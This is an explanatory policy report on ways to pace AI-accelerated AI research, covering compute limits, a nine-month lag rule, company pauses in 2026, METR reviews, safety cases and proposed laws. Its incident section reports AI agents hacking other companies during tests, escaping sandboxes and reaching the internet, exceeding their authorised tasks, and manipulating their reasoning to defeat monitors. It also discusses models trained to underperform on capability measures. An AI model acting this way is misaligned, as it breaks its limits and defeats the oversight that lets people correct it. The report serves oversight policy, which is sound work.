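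The government could instead tighten the limit as models improve. To keep every doubling at 20 months in this example, it would have to cut the share by a quarter after each one, from 5% at the start to about 0.4% for the tenth. The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting the shares according to how each company's internal models score on a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Companies would then have a reason to make their models score badly. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models on AI research tasks and looking for signs that the company had taught them to underperform.

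The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might cap that risk at around 1% a month. Even at that cap, the combined risk from three companies would reach 40% in about 17 months. A risk limit would let a company advance quickly when it had good evidence of safety and make it withdraw a dangerous model at once, but it would work only if assessors could tell safe steps from unsafe ones. The group acknowledges that companies would press assessors for lower estimates and that a hostile government could use the estimates against a company it disliked. A limit on compute share is cruder, but auditors can prove that a company broke it.

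### The nine-month lag

Suppose a developer takes three months to research and train each generation of models and immediately uses each new model to help build the next, so it completes four generations a year. If every model has to wait nine months before it can help, each generation takes 12 months and the developer completes one a year. This assumes that the work still takes three months with older models and that each generation needs help from the one before.

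The count includes only generations that build on each other. The developer could still finish a new model every three months by using models that were already old enough. It would then have four overlapping chains, each advancing one generation a year.

The rule has a much larger effect when development is fast.

| Research and training per generation | Generations a year without the lag | Generations a year with the lag |
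|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 months | 4 | 1 |
| 1 month | 12 | 1.2 |
| 1 week | 52 | 1.3 |

The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt AI will speed up research much could accept the rule, since they would expect to give up little under it. The rule would slow progress less than fixed shares at low levels of capability and more at high levels, which is closer to what the group wants. The group still thinks a well-run system of risk limits would be better.

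Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the theory behind such a lag. It calls the time needed to go once around the self-improvement loop the "generation time". If that time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, so capability can't become infinite by a fixed date, unlike in the eight-month example. But growth could still speed up if each generation brought a larger proportional gain than the last. A developer with a year between generations might also fit more improvements into each one, giving reviewers a bigger change to judge. Forethought recommends that governments consider requiring developers to report their generation times. A regulator would need those figures to choose a sensible lag.

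How much the rule would slow a developer today depends on how much its newest models help. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that giving up AI altogether would slow its progress by about 40%, so having to use older models would presumably slow it less. If the rule had taken effect in November 2026, Anthropic could have used only models that finished training by February, when Claude led under 1% of the company's research.

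The lag would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to a successor. Meanwhile, people could learn from how the model behaved outside AI research. If it handled a million requests a day for nine months, it would answer about 270 million. If monitors recognised every case of some misbehaviour, they would have a 95% chance of seeing it even if it occurred in only one answer in 90 million. A test on 100,000 conversations would give the same chance only if the misbehaviour were about 3,000 times as common. But ordinary requests don't resemble AI research, and a model could behave well with customers and badly when building its successor.

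To enforce the lag, auditors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. This is easy when the model designs a training run, but harder when it speeds up a program that both the research team and a customer product use. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, unless the exemptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Without an exemption for review, developers couldn't use their newest models to check research code. That might not matter much, since older models would have written the code.

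The rule would need to specify which updates to a model restart the nine months, or a model that kept learning might never count as finished training. A developer could also make an old model more capable by giving it better tools. The AI Futures Project mentions a more complicated version that limits the capability of models used for research instead of their age. That version would account for better tools if auditors tested the model with them.

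### Caps measured in operations

A cap can also be an absolute number of operations, the basic calculations that a chip performs. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a limit of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. He would also require US companies to register training runs above 10^25 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes much lower limits, with a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations and required approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

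Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. At the practical rate, a company with 100,000 of these chips would need about 230 days to reach Aguirre's training limit and less than six hours to reach the MIRI researchers' limit. The MIRI limit is below the training compute of some models that are already public, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could go on using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial AI and impose costs on industry.

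Aguirre would also count the operations used to prepare a model's data and to fine-tune it later towards the model's total. If a small model learns from a large model's output, the large model's training counts too, so a company couldn't avoid the cap by passing ability from one model to another. If several models work together on one answer, their combined computation counts towards the limit on running speed. Companies that own the chips would report the totals, and large clusters would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep running.

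Under this method, trial models that a person decides to discard don't count, and the count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input. If AI chose which trials to keep, the discarded ones would presumably count. The method favours research that people direct, but it gives a company a reason to have someone sign off on choices the AI has already made. Auditors would have to find out whether the person actually made the choices.

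A cap on each training run also leaves out much of the research. Transformer reports that companies use most of their research and development compute to produce data and run internal experiments, not for final training runs. A company could run thousands of experiments, each below the cap. The fixed shares would cover all of this work, because they limit a company's total compute for capability research.

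### How better algorithms weaken a cap

A fixed cap becomes less strict every year because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a training run at the cap after two years would be as capable as one nine times larger at the start. If AI sped up the research so that the yearly factor was six, it would be as capable as one 36 times larger. Forethought's 2025 paper estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, or a factor of about four a year.

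| Improvement per year | Value of the cap after two years | After three years | Time until 10^24 operations achieve what 10^27 do today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 6.3 years |
| 4 times | 16 times | 64 times | 5.0 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 216 times | 3.9 years |

The MIRI researchers' limit is a thousand times stricter than Aguirre's, but if algorithms kept improving at these rates, they would make up for that difference in only about four to six years.

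Better algorithms also make small, unmonitored groups of chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At half their full speed, 16 chips would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about eight weeks. If this continued, home computers would eventually be sufficient, and the researchers consider monitoring those morally undesirable.

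The improvement may also come in jumps. The network design behind today's language models cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A regulator that lowered its cap once a year could be far behind after such a discovery.

Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms. If algorithms improved by a factor of three a year, a cap of 10^27 operations would have to fall to about 10^26 after two years. The agency would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, including those that companies keep secret. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research that produces better algorithms for general AI, while allowing work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The researchers say such restrictions are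 normally a bad idea, but think a training cap would fail without them. Officials would also have to rely on judgement again, to decide which research makes general AI more capable.

A limit set as a share of compute has the same problem, and it also becomes less strict as a company buys more chips. If the company with 100,000 chips doubled that number every year, its 5% for capability research would grow from 5,000 chips to 20,000 in two years.

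### Research through outside firms

A company that must give 70% of its compute to outside customers could choose customers that help it with research. A partner could pay to use the company's model, have it generate training data or attempt reinforcement learning tasks, and sell the graded results back. The company could also train on its records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore require developers to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or any other data they retain from serving customers.

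Such a ban would affect the trade in outside data, on which AI companies spend billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer. One supplier, Trajectory Labs, builds training environments for several frontier developers, and its chief executive, Peter McIntyre, says the work depends heavily on scarce human experts. Much of this trade might therefore remain legal. But auditors would need to know how much of each delivery came from AI, and they might not have access to the supplier's records.

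The ban also covers data but not ideas, so a partner could use the newest model to find a better training method and sell it to the developer. If a lag rule applied only to the developer, the partner could use a newly released model for AI research nine months before the developer's staff could. The AI Futures Project thinks it would be good for the public to get models before the company's AI researchers do, because society would have more time to respond. To keep that benefit without creating a loophole, the rule would have to cover AI research by anyone who sells the results to a developer.

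### Limits that wait for a trigger

These limits would restrict AI research more than necessary if it turned out to be less dangerous than their supporters fear. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose a conditional version. The government would work out risk thresholds in advance with companies and outside experts. If AI research crossed one, the government would consider incentives to move compute and staff from the dangerous work to serving customers, building new applications, safety research or strengthening society's defences.

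Fist and colleagues suggest some thresholds, only as examples: a certain rate of improvement, an efficient AI-designed attack on a widely used encryption system, or a set amount of harm from misbehaving models. They don't claim that the automation of AI research justifies such a shift yet, and they warn that slowing AI could delay benefits such as new medicines. Even after a threshold was crossed, progress could be much faster than it is now. People who disagree about how quickly AI will improve might accept this plan, because those who expect slow progress would also expect the limits never to apply.

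But someone has to notice that AI research has crossed the threshold. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's tests showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Whether a threshold based on the rate of improvement triggered limits could therefore have depended on whose tests the government used. METR's later estimate was too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic had doubled its pace. Forethought gives a possible threshold of five times the recent pace. That would be easier to recognise, but by then reviewers would have to deal with five months' worth of progress every month.

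The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can do all of a developer's software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They warn that by the time everyone agrees it has happened, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones. They disagree about whether strict limits would be good today, but all support trying moderate ones, which would give auditors some practice.

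Fist and colleagues also want to prepare now, partly because the technology for checking compliance is immature. Power meters at a data centre might show whether its chips are training a model or running one, because training usually draws more power and peaks in a coordinated way, but a company might be able to disguise the pattern. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on such methods. Within one country, the threat of legal action might be enough to make companies comply without these methods.

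### When the limits end

A company subject to a limit can keep buying chips and then put them all into research once the limit ends. Suppose the company with 100,000 chips used half of them for capability research until a rule cut that share to 5%. If it doubles its stock each year, after two years it has 400,000 chips and uses 20,000 for capability research. If the rule then ends and the company immediately goes back to half, it can use 200,000. That is ten times what it used under the rule and four times what it used before the rule, and staff have two years of untested ideas to try. Reviewers who had kept up with the slower pace would be overwhelmed.

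The AI Futures Project describes such compute as "dry tinder" that could lead to very fast progress once an agreement collapses. Under the fixed shares, most of the chips would be serving customers, and contracts might delay switching them to research. After a pause, a company could immediately use any idle chips. When a lag rule ended, researchers could immediately use every model from the previous nine months. The group considers the problem less serious for limits that apply only in the United States, which it expects to last about a year at most because of competition with China.

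Governments could reduce the jump by lifting limits gradually. If the permitted share doubled every three months, it would take about ten months to rise from 5% to 50%. Under a lag rule, the required lag could shrink by one month at a time. At each stage, the government could test whether reviewers still caught planted faults at their normal working pace, and hold the limit steady if they didn't.

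## Whether developers stop when their own rules say stop

Recognising a dangerous change doesn't protect anyone if the company goes ahead anyway, so a binding gate also needs an approver who is free to refuse and a company that stops when the approver does refuse. Frontier developers have set most of their own gates, so the same company writes the rules, applies them and loses money when they stop a project.

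### Why the pressure grows as AI speeds up

If a developer spends 90 days producing each generation of models and 10 days reviewing it, dropping the review shortens the cycle from 100 days to 90, an 11% increase in speed. If AI cuts the production work to 9 days and the review still takes 10, dropping the review shortens the cycle from 19 days to 9, which more than doubles the speed. With W days of work and R days of review, dropping the review multiplies the speed by 1 + R/W.

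| Work per generation | Generations a year with a 10-day review | Generations a year without it | Gain from dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3.7 | 4.1 | 11% |
| 30 days | 9.1 | 12.2 | 33% |
| 9 days | 19.2 | 40.6 | 111% |
| 3 days | 28.1 | 121.7 | 333% |

If a developer keeps its reviews while a rival skips them, it falls less than half a generation behind over a year when the work on each generation takes 90 days, but 21 generations behind when the work takes 9 days. Refusing a model and sending it back for 18 days of repairs sets the developer back a fifth of a generation in the first case and two generations in the second.

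The work won't shrink to nine days soon, because experiments have to wait for chips. But METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before. If that speedup applied to the 90 days of work, the work would now take 45, and dropping the review would gain 22%. AI could also shorten the reviews, but to keep the gain at 11% when the work takes nine days, the developer would have to finish each review in one day.

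A careful company would also have more reason to keep its reviews, because it would be building many more generations of models, each on top of the last. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to check a new model before it helps build the next. But the company bears all the losses from a delay and only part of the harm from a disaster.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

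OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays in 2026. The table lists five.

| What the company stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | An attack by its agents on another company, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Probably break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
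| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | Planned for October; OpenAI still listed it as held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | The company's judgement that security and alignment needed work | At least six weeks, from November to January |

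OpenAI paused in August partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason, which was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Right after the attack, OpenAI had stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided which kinds of work could safely resume. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

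Of the five, this pause comes closest to a company following a rule it had already written. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires safeguards during development, not just before release. But the attack would probably have forced some kind of pause anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the rule contributed.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*, citing NBC News, instead dates the decision to a few hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had overstepped their tasks on US government websites. That is presumably when the pause was announced.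 The trigger was a research model that had exploited a configuration error that month to get online.

OpenAI had promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, which exposed holes that earlier checks had missed. OpenAI fixed these faults and barred internet access during frontier training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that METR and Redwood Research later reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI itself had decided when it had done enough to resume.

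In August 2026, Anthropic described its pause in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It stopped using some of the riskier environments (simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and is scored) and halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders. Anthropic had announced in July that Claude models had hacked into three companies during security tests, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Those incidents probably prompted the pause.

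Tests led to the decision to hold back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is how an approval step should work, with problems found before they cause harm. But holding back a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model to build its successor.

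Anthropic, by contrast, delayed a training run that hadn't started. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to improve alignment and better protect its model weights first, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied in January. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others.

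Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. Even this critic believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, since it released Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that autumn.

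None of the companies' accounts names the person who made the decision. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group therefore can't block anything on its own. The pauses are good evidence that leaders will stop work after an alarming incident, but little evidence of what happens when the safety staff want to stop and the leaders don't.

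The pauses were also less disruptive than they could be later. Eleven days is a modest delay when a generation takes months, but it is longer than a whole generation when the work takes nine days.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's main set of safety rules is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from September 2023, the company pledged to pause development if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced the pledge with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against.

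Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of its closest rival and pauses for six months. If the rival carries on, it will have an equally dangerous model after two months, and Anthropic will be four months behind when it resumes. The pause will have delayed the danger by two months at most, and Anthropic will have less influence over what the industry does next. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside the company, thinks that making specific commitments was a mistake and that aspirational goals work better.

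Critics reply that people had made important decisions because of the pledge. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke its promises and made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another, though he gives it credit for announcing the change in advance. Tech Trenches accepts Kaplan's logic and finds that more worrying, because nobody had to act in bad faith for the pledge to disappear once it became a disadvantage. This second criticism is more serious because any developer can use the same reasoning, and it becomes more persuasive as the gain from skipping a review grows.

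Anthropic's new policy still includes some internal checks. In a second post on it, thezvi highlights the requirement that the chief executive, another senior executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, each get a chance to veto big advances in capability. But Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and he calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

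Goals can still influence a company. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out to build an internal method for getting round its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, and Anthropic finished it nearly three months early. But meeting that goal required extra work, whereas the old pledge would have required the company to stop.

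Anthropic's record since it dropped the pledge is mixed. It held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* compares Amodei's list of the company's sacrifices with a list of its retreats compiled by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One of Calvin's examples is an alternative compliance framework that, he says, places no binding limits on internal deployment. thezvi accepts that the sacrifices were large, but suspects that other considerations forced several of them. Even if every delay was voluntary and sincere, outsiders can't rely on Anthropic to delay again. Rivals that might have matched a firm pledge to stop also can't match a decision they hear about only afterwards.

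### METR's review of May 2026

A company can also weaken a gate by accepting its own poor evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support it.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic's staff described how they used the model. METR said that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said that Anthropic had overlooked in its argument that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

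METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had since indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion, so it would presumably have refused if Anthropic had needed its approval.

Anthropic didn't need it, and the model was already on the market. The evidence then improved. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR covered them in a second review. METR had also asked for indicators that would reveal faster progress earlier, and Anthropic's next report, in August, used such indicators.

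Anthropic and METR still disagreed on whether the July models might have crossed Anthropic's warning threshold. METR thought it plausible that they had, though Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's reviews improved Anthropic's case from one report to the next, but both reviews came too late to delay the models they covered.

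### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

On 5 November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of her colleagues' study and Anthropic's new policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, thezvi reports. The same day, Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the scaling policy at Anthropic, promised a report within weeks. He said in a statement printed by ETV Bharat that it would contain the company's own analysis of its pace, where it stood in relation to the policy, and new safety measures.

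Anthropic partly answered the question five days later, in an amendment to its prospectus. It wrote that it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Eight days before the amendment, it had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The system card is compatible with the amendment, because it concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the company's overall pace. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

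The policy gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5.2 is close to that. The other, as Zinner explains, is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years of progress at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

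Under the second route, Anthropic can either observe the doubling or expect it. This is sensible, because test scores reflect research that people and AI have already done, and a company that waited for a clear trend would act too late. But the decision then depends on forecasts. Anthropic removed its forecasts from METR's public report, and the prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

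Under the policy, crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. By that point, the company plans to be recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and risk reports that outsiders can review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

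A threshold that triggers only close monitoring can warn a company of danger, but it doesn't require the company to stop. Monitoring may still be the right response for a company acting alone, since it could expose sabotage without giving rivals the lead.

Anthropic has since gone somewhat beyond these plans. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced voluntary steps alongside proposals for legislation. As a trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make the next generation more capable. During the wait, it may still use the model for safety and security work once it has judged internal use safe.

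This 14-day wait is the closest any developer has publicly come to adopting a gate on a new model's first use for research, and it gives people time to examine the model. It is only about a twentieth of the nine months in the AI Futures Project's lag rule. If each generation took 90 days of work and had to wait for the last, the 14 extra days would slow Anthropic by 13%. If each took 9 days, they would slow it by 61%. Anthropic has therefore adopted the wait while it still causes little delay relative to the length of a generation. Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and that it could call the rule off because the rule is only an experiment.

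### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal gate. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends that developers require structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The earlier paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to decisions about developing a model and using it internally.

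A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release because the model is still changing. A team can test the latest saved copy and argue that the next stage will be safe, but a new ability may appear halfway through that stage. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". A team could make a stronger argument about the model's surroundings, for example that the model can't reach the internet and that monitors would notice if it tried.

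ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a procedure in which several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The reviewers would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

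Individual vetoes would be a considerable improvement on advice that leaders can reject. If three reviewers decided independently and each had a 60% chance of refusing an unacceptable run, at least one would refuse 94% of the time. If shared pressure made all three decide the same way every time, the figure would stay at 60%. Of the three roles, only the head of safety's job does not depend directly on research progress. Performance reviews might not help much either if they also reward managers for finishing runs on time.

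Under its August rules, OpenAI also expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Under the September guidelines, the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The automatic pause helps with the last condition for a binding gate because stopping no longer depends on someone remembering, or daring, to stop the run. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to create training data or grade answers, so that they can remove its influence.

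Monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that it added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered. But that share stays about the same whether a generation takes 90 days or 9, while a 10-day review takes up a larger share of the time as generations get shorter. The temptation to drop monitoring should therefore grow more slowly than the temptation to drop the review.

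By November, OpenAI was describing part of this as its practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The company acknowledges that its requirements slow releases. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, wording that leaves open how often this happens.

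OpenAI's own staff would still write and judge the safety cases, and internal reviewers can miss mistakes. When METR, an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had accepted an argument with a miscounted survey answer and a gap in its reasoning.

### Embedded evaluators and capability checkpoints

Embedded evaluators could find such problems earlier. They are outside reviewers who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei proposed them in September, in his first essay on pacing. He argued that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An embedded evaluator could look at what the company had left out. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators,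 and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has supported the idea.

Such evaluators could answer some of the objections to Anthropic's voluntary steps. They could check when pretraining began, whether a team used a new model for capability research on the tenth day, and whether a project exempted as safety work deserved the exemption. If a review board refused a run, the evaluators could confirm that nobody had started it under another name.

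But access doesn't give the evaluators the power to stop a run they consider dangerous if the company disagrees. Their influence would depend on whether they could tell a regulator or the public. The company might limit what they can disclose, since Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's study. McCandlish has stressed, though, that the study was separate from the new programme, so the embedded evaluators may get different terms.

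Under a capability checkpoint, a developer or the industry decides in advance which safeguards a model must have by the time it reaches a certain level of ability. Once a model reaches that level, the developer may not continue until it has demonstrated the safeguards. Setting the standard early matters because a company with a promising model and a release date will be tempted to decide that its existing safeguards are good enough. Amodei's version ties safety and security standards to a model's capability and would let the authorities halt training or deployment if the model fell short.

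In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI proposes a series of thresholds limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would have to provide evidence that their safeguards are adequate. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to help determine when a model reaches a threshold. It hasn't specified the first threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

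Monitoring is a sensible place to start. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a September blog post that models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful to monitors. Kumari reports that the company expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit the pace of development. A checkpoint would turn that expectation into a rule requiring a developer to halt development if its monitors stopped working.

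If only one company adopts checkpoints, they have the same weakness as Anthropic's old pledge. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, while shared rules would let each developer know what its rivals had to do. In the earlier example, the developer that fell 21 generations behind would fall no further behind if its rival also had to spend 10 days on review. In August, Pachocki had already called for tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries".

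Some critics think these repairs are not enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that careful operations and moderate caution, which solve most problems with today's systems, will be enough for much more capable ones.

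Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a much weaker promise than Anthropic's from 2023, which required a pause whenever the company couldn't keep its own models safe, even if it believed that someone eventually could.

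## Gates imposed by law or treaty

A developer can't repeal a law the way it can drop its own rules, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. In a notice of 3 September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all promised to stop if their technology outran their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to back up the promise. This was somewhat unfair, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both just paused some of their training, although each company had decided for itself when to stop and resume.

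A government that takes over approval needs the power to stop a training run as well as a release, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Its reviewers need access to the code, data and test results before each step, and enough expertise to judge them. The law also has to specify what happens if the reviewers miss the deadline. If the company may then go ahead, a delay lets it take the step without approval.

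The table compares six arrangements, most of them only proposals.

| Arrangement | What officials could stop | Access | If the review is late | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training, changes and release | Before development | Developer waits | In committee since September 2026 |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Self-improvement, training and deployment | Continuous, through embedded auditors | Self-improvement stays banned | Announced in September 2026 |
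| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems already offered to customers | After an incident | No advance review | In committee since July 2026 |
| OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law | Nothing | Before public release | Developer may release the model | Published in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Availability in the European Union | On request | No advance review | Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Nothing | An outside auditor checks the company's controls | No advance review | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |

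### Bills that would stop training

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September and Casar in the House the next day. It would begin with a pause on training, modifying or fine-tuning advanced systems, and on deploying any that weren't already public. The House bill defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations. A company with 100,000 H100 chips could perform that many in under two and a half days, so the pause would cover all frontier training.

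Because the pause also covers modifications, a developer couldn't improve an existing frontier model through 300 small changes that each seemed too minor to need approval. But unless the bill makes an exception, the pause would stop a developer from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous fault.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Press accounts differ on how strong the gate would be after that. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that they would also need authorisation to develop a covered model. If companies only had to submit plans, the department would know about a training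 run but might have no say until the model was finished and in use for the company's research. The department could still order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled.

The bill would ban some forms of self-improvement outright. According to Roll Call, the banned "superintelligence precursor characteristics" include a system's capacity to modify its own functions, deceive people or help design weapons of mass destruction. Casar said in a statement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* that the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Anthropic could reply that its staff still direct the research, so Claude isn't developing AI instead of them.

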